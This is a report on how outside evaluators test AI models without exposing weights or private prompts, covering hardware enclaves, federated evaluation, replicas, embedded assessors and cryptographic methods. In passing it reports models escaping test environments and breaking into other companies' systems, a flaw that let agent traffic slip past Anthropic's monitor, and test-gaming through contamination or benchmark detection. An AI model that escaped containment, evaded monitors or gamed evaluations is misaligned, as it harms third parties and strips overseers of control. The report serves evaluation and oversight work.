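# Testing AI Systems in Enclaves, Federated Clean Rooms and Digital Twins Without Exposing Weights or Private Data

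## What each side needs to keep secret, and what a test result has to show

An outside evaluation of an AI model is a test that an organisation other than the developer designs and reports on. Governments and researchers run these tests to find out what a model can do, whether it will help with something dangerous, and whether the developer's own account of it is accurate. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Secrecy on both sides complicates these tests. Most leading companies sell answers from their models without releasing the models, and evaluators often hold questions or personal records that they cannot show to the company. Confidential testing aims to produce a trustworthy result while keeping this material secret. The evaluator can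 run the test inside protected hardware, send the model to where the data is stored, or replace the data or the live system with an artificial copy.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Google DeepMind faced this problem in 2026. The institute, as the evaluator, has an unpublished set of prompts designed to draw harmful content out of a model in Singapore's context. Google DeepMind, as the model owner, does not publish the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (the numbers the model learned in training) or its inference code (the software that uses those weights to turn a prompt into an answer).

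Evaluators ordinarily run the test through the owner's application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send prompts and receive answers. The prompts arrive on Google's servers in plain text. Google can promise not to log them, and some developers offer "zero data retention" terms, but Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, see no clear way for an evaluator to check that a company honours them. Because of this risk, the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on what they call a semi-private set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the company's API.

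Google could instead send the weights to the institute in Singapore. The prompts would stay at home, but a single leak of the institute's copy could put the weights in anyone's hands. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark. In a 2026 pilot, the institute and Google DeepMind ran the test without either seeing the other's secret. The nonprofit OpenMined writes in its account of the pilot, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that one side had always had to take the risk before.

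### What each party protects

The weights are the most obvious thing a model owner needs to keep secret. Bucknall and colleagues also list the architecture (the number, type and size of the network's layers), the training methods and data, the procedure for choosing among possible outputs, the details of the safeguards, and the model's version. An owner that can conceal which version it is showing can give evaluators a cautious one and customers a more useful one.

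The evaluator has fewer things to keep secret, just its prompts and its scoring method. If a model owner knows that a classifier will be scored only on the share of true cases it catches, the owner can make it flag nearly everything, which raises the score but makes the product worse. Some prompts are also dangerous in themselves, since a test of cyberattack skills may contain material that a government does not want in a company's logs.

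Often there is also a data holder, such as a hospital with patient scans or a company with customer records, which may or may not be the evaluator. The data is about other people, so a contract between organisations does not settle whether it can be shared, and data protection law can block a transfer that both organisations want.

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict between owner and evaluator in set notation. Let $P_M$ be the information that the model owner wants to keep private and $R_E$ the information that the evaluator requires from the owner. Let $P_E$ be the information that the evaluator wants to keep private and $R_M$ the information that the owner requires from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when $P_M \cap R_E$ and $P_E \cap R_M$ are both nonempty. The first intersection can include the model's internals, because an evaluator can do more with access to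 them. The second can include the evaluator's prompts. The owner does not need the prompts themselves, but it wants to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed bounds, and the simplest way to check is to monitor the evaluation, which reveals the prompts.

### Contamination

Evaluators keep their prompts secret mainly to prevent contamination, which happens when test material gets into a model's training data. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compare this to a student seeing the exam questions in advance. Contamination can happen by accident, because developers train on enormous amounts of text, which can include logged prompts or copied web pages. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and others that found strong signs of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models tested.

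Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how much a score rises when the test appears in the training data. They trained small language models from scratch on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies barely changed the scores, but at around 100 copies they jumped to the maximum. The inflation grew with contamination and model size. When the team reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, scores fell back to nearly zero, the level of models that had never seen the test. The models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics that carried over to the altered problems.

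It is less certain how far this applies to commercial models. The largest model in the experiment had 344 million weights, which is small by commercial standards, and the effect of contamination grew with size in models trained on a fixed amount of text per weight. When the team trained models for longer on fresh text, contamination mattered less, and the larger models lost their advantage sooner. Yet a single copy of the test made almost every model better at predicting the reference solutions than clean training ever could, by the team's extrapolation, even though the scores had not yet changed. An evaluator cannot see a closed model's training text and so cannot estimate how often the test appears in it, which seems reason enough to keep the prompts secret.

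Secrecy does not prevent selective reporting. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many private variants of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good and their scores had differed only by random noise, the best score would on average have been about two standard deviations too high, even if no questions had leaked. The paper discloses that several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. A sealed test with secret prompts is open to the same abuse if the model's owner can repeat it and choose which run to publish.

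### How much of the model the evaluator sees

Evaluators describe their access to a model as black-, grey- or white-box. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) turns these into three access levels that also cover how much the owner tells the evaluator about the model.

| Access level | What the evaluator gets | What it can do with it | What the owner risks |
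|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning; minimal information | Look for dangerous abilities and ways round the safeguards by asking | Little beyond what a customer could learn |
| AL2, grey-box | Some internal signals, such as log-probabilities or selected activations; substantial information | Measure with less noise and search for weaknesses in a more targeted way | Clues to the architecture |
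| AL3, white-box | Weights, activations and gradients; comprehensive information | Study the mechanisms behind an answer and alter the model | The model itself, unless some technical barrier keeps the evaluator from copying it |

Activations are the intermediate values a network computes, and gradients show how a small change in each weight would change the output. Log-probabilities record the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. An evaluator can use them to get the probability of a given answer directly, instead of asking the same question many times and counting the answers. But they also reveal some of the model's design, because a determined evaluator can use them to work out the size of its hidden layers.

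The boundaries between access levels are not firm. Hurel and colleagues, who adopt the same levels, put fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own examples) under grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues put it under white-box access. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that, in practice, evaluators often got black-box access and had days rather than weeks to use it.

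### Ways to test without handing over the secret

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that whoever operates the machine cannot read it. The model's owner sends in the weights, the evaluator sends in the prompts, software that both have approved runs the test, and only the agreed results come out. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that lets both sides check which software is running. They still have to trust the companies and software involved. Trask and colleagues think that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the guarantee, and that a flaw in any layer of the software inside the enclave could also break it.

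When private records cannot leave their holder, the model can be sent to them. In a federated evaluation, each data holder runs the model and the test code on its own machines and returns only the results. MedPerf, a platform from the benchmark consortium MLCommons, does this for medical AI. In a clean room, which is similar, the parties run agreed computations on private data and receive agreed outputs. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a similar arrangement at the video platform Dailymotion in 2023. Dailymotion put its recommendation data on a secure server, gave outside researchers mock data for writing their code, then reviewed the code and ran it. The researchers found that the platform's algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos, and they never saw the data. Federated evaluation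 on its own protects the data holder but exposes the model owner's weights, because the model runs on someone else's computer.

The remaining option is to test on a copy that contains no secrets. The evaluator can replace private records or prompts with synthetic data, which are artificial but resemble the originals. For an AI agent, which acts on other software as well as answering questions, the evaluator can build a replica of its working environment, such as a simulated email server or hospital booking system. The evaluator then has to show that the copy resembles the original in the ways that matter to the test.

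Unlike a static replica, a digital twin receives data from its live original and changes along with it. If a hospital adds a ward in June, a working twin will include that ward, but a static replica built in March will not.

It also matters whether a test covers a model or a system. A model is the trained network. A system is the model plus the interface, data connections and safety filters a company adds, and the setting in which people use it. The EU AI Act likewise treats models as components of systems, and the European Commission says that an AI agent will typically count as a system because it has an interface. One model can be part of many systems with quite different risks. Testing only the weights in an enclave gives no information about the filters a company adds.

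Under Chapter VI of the EU AI Act, a "regulatory sandbox" is a framework in which a public authority supervises a company while it develops and tests an innovative system for a limited time, under an agreed plan. Engineers also call a sealed test environment a sandbox, but none of the arrangements in this report is a regulatory sandbox. The Act's definition does not require sealed hardware or hiding anything from the evaluator. A company could use an enclave inside a regulatory sandbox, or use either without the other. Every member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027. A company can ask for written proof of what it did there and use it to help show that it complies with the Act.

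### From a score to a claim about the deployed system

Suppose the Singapore test had found that the model gave a harmful answer to 4% of the prompts. (The figure is invented.) A ministry that reads this wants to know about the chatbot its citizens are using. To get from the figure to the chatbot it has to accept four claims:

1. The score describes this run.
2. The run used this model.
3. This model is the one deployed.
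4. It will behave the same way in live use.

An ordinary bug can make a score misrepresent the run. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used piece of test software marked only about 70% of the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions as correct. They caught the bug because they could feed in the reference solutions and see the grades. An evaluator who receives only a total score from a sealed run has fewer chances to notice such a bug.

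An outside tester can't easily tell whether a run used the model that the owner named, because an API returns text and the text does not identify its source. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider could exploit this by serving a compressed version of the model, mixing in answers from a cheaper one at random, or detecting the benchmark's questions and treating them differently.

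A company can pass a flawless test and then serve customers a different model, because attestation covers only what ran inside the enclave. Singh and colleagues point out that the version on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard is not guaranteed to match the one behind the public API. A provider can also use a different model for only some of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a way to detect this from the text alone. On real services, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with a false alarm rate of at most 6.9%. The method is useful but falls well short of proof. It also relies on how surprising each answer is for the claimed model, which an outsider can apparently compute only with access to that model's probabilities. The honest services in the trial ran Qwen and Gemma models, whose weights are public.

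Evaluators sometimes have good reason to test a version of a model that differs from the deployed one. To find the upper limit of the model's dangerous abilities, they ask for a version without safeguards, which the company never sells. The result is evidence of what the model could do if the safeguards failed, and the ministry should not read it as the rate of harmful answers in the chatbot.

The remaining question is whether the score reflects behaviour in live use. Under contamination, the model has memorised test questions, so even an accurate score from the right model can overstate how well it will handle users' questions. A company that publishes only its luckiest run also overstates live performance, though less severely. The score may also fail to match live behaviour if the live system has different instructions, tools or filters from the one tested.

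The model may also behave differently because something reveals that a test is under way. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen cars whose software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to recognise an official emissions test, and weakened the emission controls when it detected no test. They observe that an AI developer would not need such sophisticated detection, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. Hiding the prompts from the owner conceals the details of the test, but the owner still knows that a test is taking place.

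## Choosing the testing arrangement

An evaluator can choose an arrangement in four steps:

1. Write down the claim that the test should support.
2. List what each party has to keep secret, from whom and for how long.
3. Find the least access to the model that could support the claim.
4. Pick an arrangement that gives this access and keeps these secrets.

It helps to take the steps in this order. Enclaves are good for scoring a set of weights, so an evaluator who has already rented one will be tempted to look for a score, even when the real concern is how a company supervises its agents.

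The claim should specify the model version, the setting, the behaviour and the result that would count as failure. For example, "The chatbot is safe in Singapore" is too vague to test, but "This version, with the instructions and filters that customers get, refuses at least 95% of these 1,000 requests" is specific enough. Because the second claim includes the filters, it can't be tested on the bare weights.

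The second step removes some secrets from the list, such as model weights that are already public. Prompts used only once need protection until the test is over, but a benchmark meant to last for years has to stay out of the training data of every model trained in that time.

For the third step, Hurel and colleagues, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI, offer a matrix that rates types of access by security risk. They count six types, but the printed matrix splits some of them and has eight rows. The seven risks are theft of the model, reconstruction of the methods behind it, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login credentials, and access that continues after its end date. Another column rates "weaponisation", the harm that could follow. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access, and a "low" rating means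 that the access contributes only indirectly.

Sending prompts and reading answers is rated high-risk only for bypassing safeguards. It is rated medium-risk for theft, because someone can train an imitation model on the answers. Reading the model's internals is rated high-risk for theft and accidental exposure. Permission to change the model is the most dangerous type of access overall, with high ratings for tampering, bypassing safeguards, weaponisation and lingering access. An evaluator who needs log-probabilities should therefore request those rather than access to the weights.

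The ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google supported the project. The matrix covers only the risks of a developer granting access, so an evaluator has to weigh these against the dangers that a narrow test would miss. Logging and reviewing the evaluator's sessions, one of the recommended protections against theft, would also show the owner the evaluator's prompts.

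### Three claims worked through

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a chatbot refuses at least 95% of 1,000 unpublished harmful requests. The requests must stay secret from the chatbot's owner for years, and the weights from the evaluator. The evaluator needs only the answers to count refusals, so black-box access is enough. An enclave suits this test, provided the owner loads the chatbot's instructions and filters along with the weights.

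There is a cheaper compromise. The evaluator can draw 200 of the prompts at random, send them through the ordinary API and never use them again. If the chatbot refuses 190, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{200}} \approx 0.03,$$

or three percentage points. Running all 1,000 would narrow it to about 1.4 points. The API sample also tests the service that customers use, filters included. The enclave is worth its cost when the evaluator needs the tighter margin or plans to repeat the test on later models.

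Suppose a developer advertises a model as finding 90% of the cancers in chest scans, and an evaluator wants to check this at five hospitals. The patients' records have to stay secret from everyone outside each hospital, and the developer may want to keep the weights secret from the hospitals. The evaluator needs the model's outputs and the confirmed diagnoses in the same place, but doesn't need access to the model's internals. If the developer will let the weights run on the hospitals' machines, federated evaluation is the simplest choice. If not, the hospitals and the developer need an enclave, and the hospitals' lawyers have to decide whether sending encrypted records to someone else's cloud counts as a transfer. Synthetic scans are useful for debugging the test code, but a 90% score on them would be weak evidence of how well the model finds cancer in real patients.

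In the third case, a company has given an AI agent access to its invoices and email and wants to know whether the agent will stay within its permissions. This involves two claims. The first is about what the agent would do given the chance to misbehave. A replica suits this test because provoking the agent in the live system could cause real losses. However, a replica can fail to contain the agent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists incidents in which models undergoing tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached the internet and broke into other organisations' systems. The second claim is that the company's own controls would catch the agent, and testing it requires examining the controls in use. The evaluator does not need the weights for either claim, but does need a complete record of the agent's actions.

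### An API with a no-logging contract

The cheapest way to protect prompts is for the model's owner to promise not to keep them, but the terms kept changing in 2026. In June, Anthropic announced that it would store all customer data from its most capable models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days to help spot cyberattacks. In September, it offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until a new system was ready, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026).

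*Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Metz) describes the early version that followed in November. Customers must still keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but in their own cloud storage and under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the stored data for signs of an attack and alerts both the customer and Anthropic if it finds any. Only the customer can read the text.

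These terms are meant for customers, and an evaluator would want to negotiate for more. A test of cyberattack skills looks just like an attack, so the scans would probably raise alarms, from which the owner could learn roughly when the testing took place. More importantly, the terms cover only storage, and prompts still reach the model in plain text. OpenAI is testing a service, which Metz calls private inference, that would hide prompts from OpenAI even during processing.

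An evaluator can catch some breaches by planting a unique string of characters in the prompts and later asking newer models to complete it. If a model succeeds, the prompts have very likely reached its training data, but failure doesn't rule this out. A no-logging contract therefore suits prompts whose exposure would be a nuisance, and is a poor fit for a benchmark that took years to build.

### Evaluators inside the company

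Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work within the developer's organisation, usually in its offices, with access to internal systems, staff and documents. Regulators have long done something similar at banks and nuclear plants. According to Charnock and colleagues, the first embedded assessment of an AI developer took place in March 2026, when one staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing a single environment variable (a setting that programs read from the computer they run on) made the system misclassify an agent's traffic, which made monitoring much less likely. An evaluator working through an API could not have seen this flaw, and a replica would have contained it only if the builders had happened to copy it.

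Questions like these need access to the live organisation:

- Do the monitors cover everywhere that agents work, and do staff act on the alerts?
- What are the agents allowed to do today?
- Did anything in training reward the model for deceiving its overseers?
- Have models already tried to get round their controls in everyday internal use?
- What do employees know that the documents leave out?

Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could reproduce some of this for a remote evaluator. They object that the evaluator would struggle to verify the copy, and that the original changes constantly as the company retrains its models and gives them new tools.

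Working on site does not guarantee full access. In July and August 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the researchers planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Charnock and colleagues add that the team could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

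In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, office space and roughly the access that its own risk assessors have. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists what remains off limits: customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. OpenAI followed in November with four assessors on narrower terms:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives their aim as finding out whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.
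- **METR** is to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The two have also provisionally agreed on a second test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
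- **Goodfire** analyses the internal workings of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to a consultant than an inspector.

The companies cannot all edit or hold back the same things:

| Arrangement | Who decides to publish | What the company can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Anthropic has to approve | Anything, since it can refuse approval |
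| Anthropic, second tier | The evaluator | Redacted passages, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | The evaluator | Narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the content |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research | Apollo Research | Confidential material, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

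Apollo also accepted a restriction on publishing what employees tell it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rule, which lets Apollo publish such information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That right matters a good deal because it at least lets readers see the limits of the evidence.

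OpenAI can also ask an evaluator to delay publication. The principles it published in September include a chance to fix problems before the evaluator publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols that provide for "responsible disclosure periods". A delay is reasonable when a report describes a security hole that someone could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how a model behaved in training.

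Embedding assessors at the company does not keep their test prompts secret, because they work on the company's computers, often under supervision, and the company can see what they run. A team that wants to use a secret benchmark on site still needs an enclave or something like it.

### How much access to give

Developers have good reasons to keep access narrow. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Assessors working inside a company can also learn secrets by accident, by overhearing a conversation or seeing a nearby screen, and may later take a job with a competitor. Some of what they see would help criminals. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives this as one reason to show sensitive information to evaluators and have them publish their conclusions,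 rather than publish the information itself. A court may also order a company to disclose an assessor's report. Charnock and colleagues cite a US court order requiring the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach.

Evaluators reply that narrow access lets a company choose the evidence used to assess it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo by citing technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx values interviews because employees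 point out what outsiders miss. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. METR had argued in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

Companies and their evaluators disagree most sharply over information that is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Details of how a company trains its models would help a rival, but they might also explain why a model learned to deceive. No redaction rule can settle such cases in advance, so it matters who decides them. Companies have more leverage because they choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. METR and Redwood stood by the findings of their report on the Hugging Face incident, but acknowledged that they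 had made judgment calls in it partly out of fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents.

Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators get whatever they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse, and that they publish detailed reports at least quarterly. To protect IP, they point to patent cases, where lawyers inspect source code on a locked-down computer and take no copies away, and to bank supervision, where some senior US examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. These measures address developers' fear of leaks fairly well but do less about their fear of embarrassment, which the paper treats as a risk that developers mostly have to accept.

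My reading of the dispute would favour neither side across the board: the claim decides.

Narrow access is enough to test a claim about a model's answers, such as its refusal rate. An assessment proves rather little about the developer's own safeguards if the developer picks the documents and witnesses.

### What the law requires

The law does not settle how much access an evaluator should get. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models. According to Hurel and colleagues, signatories commit to giving these evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal components and model versions without safeguards where appropriate. An evaluator can cite this commitment when asking for more than API access, but the company can still dispute what counts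 as sufficient.

Charnock and colleagues quote two duties that Illinois's SB 315 places on large frontier developers. Developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. An auditor can do much of that work with documents and interviews, so the duty to hire one does not by itself determine whether anyone outside the company gets to test the model.

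### Cryptographic alternatives

Three cryptographic methods could in principle replace the enclave, and with it the need to trust a chip maker. They protect different things.

With a **zero-knowledge proof**, the owner publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. The owner then runs the model on the evaluator's prompt and returns the answer with a mathematical proof that the committed weights produced it. The evaluator learns nothing else about the weights. But the owner has to read the prompt to run the model, so this method does not keep a benchmark secret from the owner.

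**Homomorphic encryption** lets the owner run the model on prompts that the evaluator has encrypted. Only the evaluator can decrypt the answers. This hides the prompts from the owner, who doesn't have to share the weights. On its own, it doesn't assure the evaluator that the owner used the right model.

In **secure multi-party computation**, several computers work on data that none of them can read. To share a secret number $x$ between two computers, its holder picks a random number $r$ and sends $r$ to one and $x - r$ to the other, with the arithmetic wrapping round at a large fixed number. Each computer sees only a random number. The computers can add shared numbers without communicating, but to multiply them they must exchange messages or use material prepared beforehand. The method hides both prompts and weights as long as the computers' operators do not pool their shares. It does not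 prove which weights the owner put in, and its simpler versions assume that everyone follows the protocol.

The obstacle is the amount of computation. A language model performs billions of multiplications for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and each method adds a great deal of work to each multiplication. For zero-knowledge proofs, *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported that proving one run of a model with 13 billion weights took just under 15 minutes. For homomorphic encryption, *THOR* (Moon and colleagues, 2025) reported that one run of BERT-base, a model with only about 110 million weights, took around ten minutes on a single graphics processor. For multi-party computation, *PUMA* (Dong and colleagues, 2023) reported that a model with 7 billion weights needed about five minutes per token. At *PUMA*'s speed, 1,000 answers of 100 tokens each would take nearly a year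 if generated one after another. Newer systems may well be faster, but they are still far from handling models of commercial size.

The methods can also change what the evaluator measures. Encrypted arithmetic handles some of a model's functions badly, so engineers often replace them with approximations. The evaluator then has to show that the approximate model behaves like the original.

An enclave runs the model's ordinary software on ordinary numbers and slows it far less than cryptographic methods do. That is why the Singapore pilot could test a commercial model, and why pilots with large models use hardware enclaves.

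### The options compared

| Arrangement | What it hides | What it can establish | Main cost | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API with a no-logging contract | Weights from the evaluator; prompts only by promise | How the live service answers | Fees and negotiation | The model's internals; whether the owner kept its promise |
| Enclave | Weights from the evaluator and prompts from the owner | That the agreed software produced the score | Special hardware and engineering on both sides | Filters, tools and users left outside |
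| Federated evaluation or clean room | Records from everyone but their holder; weights only with added protection | Performance on real records | Set-up and staff at each site | Places that do not take part |
| Synthetic data | The real records or prompts | Performance on the artificial examples | Showing that they resemble the originals | Anything the copy lacks |
| Replica | The live system and its data | What an agent does in staged situations, including dangerous ones | Building the copy and keeping it current | The real monitors and the staff behind them |
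| Embedded assessors | Sensitive details from the public, but not prompts from the owner | How the developer's safeguards work in practice | Months of staff time and vetting | Whatever the company rules out of scope |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights from the evaluator | That the committed weights produced the answer | Very heavy computation for the owner | Prompts that the owner must not see |
| Homomorphic encryption | Prompts from the owner and weights from the evaluator | How the model answers, if the owner ran the right one | Extremely heavy computation | Large models at a useful speed |
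| Multi-party computation | Prompts and weights from the other parties | How the model answers, if the owner supplied the right weights | Heavy computation and network traffic | Large models at a useful speed |

An evaluator can combine arrangements when one leaves a gap. For instance, after a refusal test in an enclave, an embedded assessor with access to the company's servers could compare the fingerprint of the deployed weights with the one recorded in the enclave.

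## Running a test inside a hardware enclave

An enclave suits the refusal test with 1,000 unpublished prompts only if the evaluator and the model's owner can each check what software the enclave has loaded before sending it anything. Most of the engineering goes into making that check hard to spoof.

### Checking what an enclave is running

The check starts with secret numbers, unique to each chip, that the manufacturer burns into the hardware. Trask and colleagues explain that the chip uses these numbers to derive a private key and a matching public key. It signs messages with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to verify the signature. The manufacturer publishes a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. A cloud company can't forge a signature on an ordinary server because it never learns the private key. If the secret numbers leaked, or if the manufacturer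 mishandled the keys behind its certificates, a fraudster could pass off any computer as an enclave.

The chip also creates a temporary key each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. It uses this key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. An engineer at the data centre who copied the memory or the disk would get only scrambled data. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, adds that an enclave disables debugging tools, which normally let an administrator pause a program and read its data. The hardware has to enforce these protections, since an administrator can get round a purely software barrier by loading more software.

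Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor, so the protection has to cover the GPU and the connection to it. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with this kind of protection built in. In one design, software in the main processor's enclave decrypts the weights, then re-encrypts them and sends them to the GPU. In another, only the GPU can get the key, and the main processor passes along data it can't read.

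Encrypted memory keeps outsiders from reading what is inside the enclave, but it doesn't stop a program inside from sending the prompts out. The evaluator therefore needs to know which programs are loaded, and the enclave identifies them by their hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. The hash of loaded software is called its software measurement.

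An enclave loads its software in layers: the firmware, the core of the operating system, the programs that start other programs, and finally the application that runs the test. Each layer hashes the next before handing over control. A common method is to fold the hashes into one running value. If $L_i$ is layer number $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two strings end to end, then

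$$r_i = H\big(r_{i-1} \,\|\, H(L_i)\big).$$

The final value depends on every layer and the order in which the layers loaded. A tampered operating system can't hide the change, because the firmware adds the system's hash to the running value before the system starts.

These hashes describe the software as the machine loaded it, and software can change afterwards. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins. An administrator could wait until the evaluator had checked the hashes, then log in and rewrite the code. Enclave software therefore has to leave out remote login and support for a keyboard, mouse and screen. They also speculate that if a highly capable model tried to alter its own weights or test environment, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. That would require measuring the software again during the run, since a hash taken at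 loading does not reflect later changes.

When the evaluator asks for proof, the chip produces a signature

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{\text{chip}}(r,\; n,\; k).$$

Here $r$ stands for the software measurements, $n$ is a nonce (a random number the evaluator has just generated), and $k$ is a public key the enclave created when it started. The signed report containing these values is the attestation.

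The nonce prevents replay. Suppose a dishonest operator ran the approved software in March, saved the signed report, and loaded altered software in June. The March report would still have a genuine signature and the right hashes. But it wouldn't contain the nonce the evaluator chose in June, so the evaluator would reject it.

The key $k$ prevents the operator from passing off another enclave's report as the altered machine's. The operator could forward the evaluator's nonce to an unaltered enclave in another building and get back a valid report. But the evaluator encrypts the prompts so that only the private key matching $k$ can decrypt them, and that private key exists only inside the unaltered enclave, so the altered machine couldn't read the prompts.

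The evaluator then has to compare the software measurements with the right values, but a hash doesn't show what the software does. Reproducible builds solve this. Developers publish the source code and set up the build, the process that turns source code into a runnable program, to produce exactly the same file every time. (Ordinary builds often differ slightly, for instance because the tools insert the date.) The evaluator can read the source, build the program on its own computer and hash the result. If the hash matches the one in the signed report, the enclave has loaded the code that the evaluator read.

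An evaluator without the staff to do this can rely on someone else's rebuild. Every honest rebuilder gets the same hash, so one published mismatch is enough to expose a swap. Trask and colleagues recommend a design in which each participant checks the signed report itself rather than relying on the other party's verdict or a central service.

Nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, because the companies don't publish the source. The evaluator has to trust the chip maker for these, as it already does for the signature. The evaluator can still refuse a chip whose firmware is too old, because the signing key depends on the firmware's security version, so the machine can't misreport that version. Every customer also gets the same code at this level, so a cloud operator can't use it to target one evaluator.

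The evaluator releases the prompts, and the owner releases the weights, only if every value matches. They can automate this step with a key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe one that stores the decryption key for data already on the cloud company's disks and releases the key only to an enclave whose signed report matches the approved values.

### When two users share the machine

These measures protect a customer from the company that rents out the computer, but a double-blind evaluation puts two customers on one machine, and they also need protection from each other. If the model's owner wrote all the software, the owner could include a line that copies each prompt to its own server. The enclave would run this program exactly as written, and the signed report would correctly identify it.

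Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a commercial service can hide a customer's prompts from the cloud company and still leave the customer relying on the model owner's word about what the software does with them. To check that claim, the customer must be able to inspect how the data moves through the software.

Trask and colleagues explain the remedy with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. They agree on a short open-source program that takes two numbers, reports which is larger, deletes everything and shuts down. One of them starts an enclave with this program, and both check the signed report before entering their balances. They can do so safely because both read and approved the whole program in advance. This is a form of multi-party computation that avoids the heavy mathematics but requires them to trust the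 hardware.

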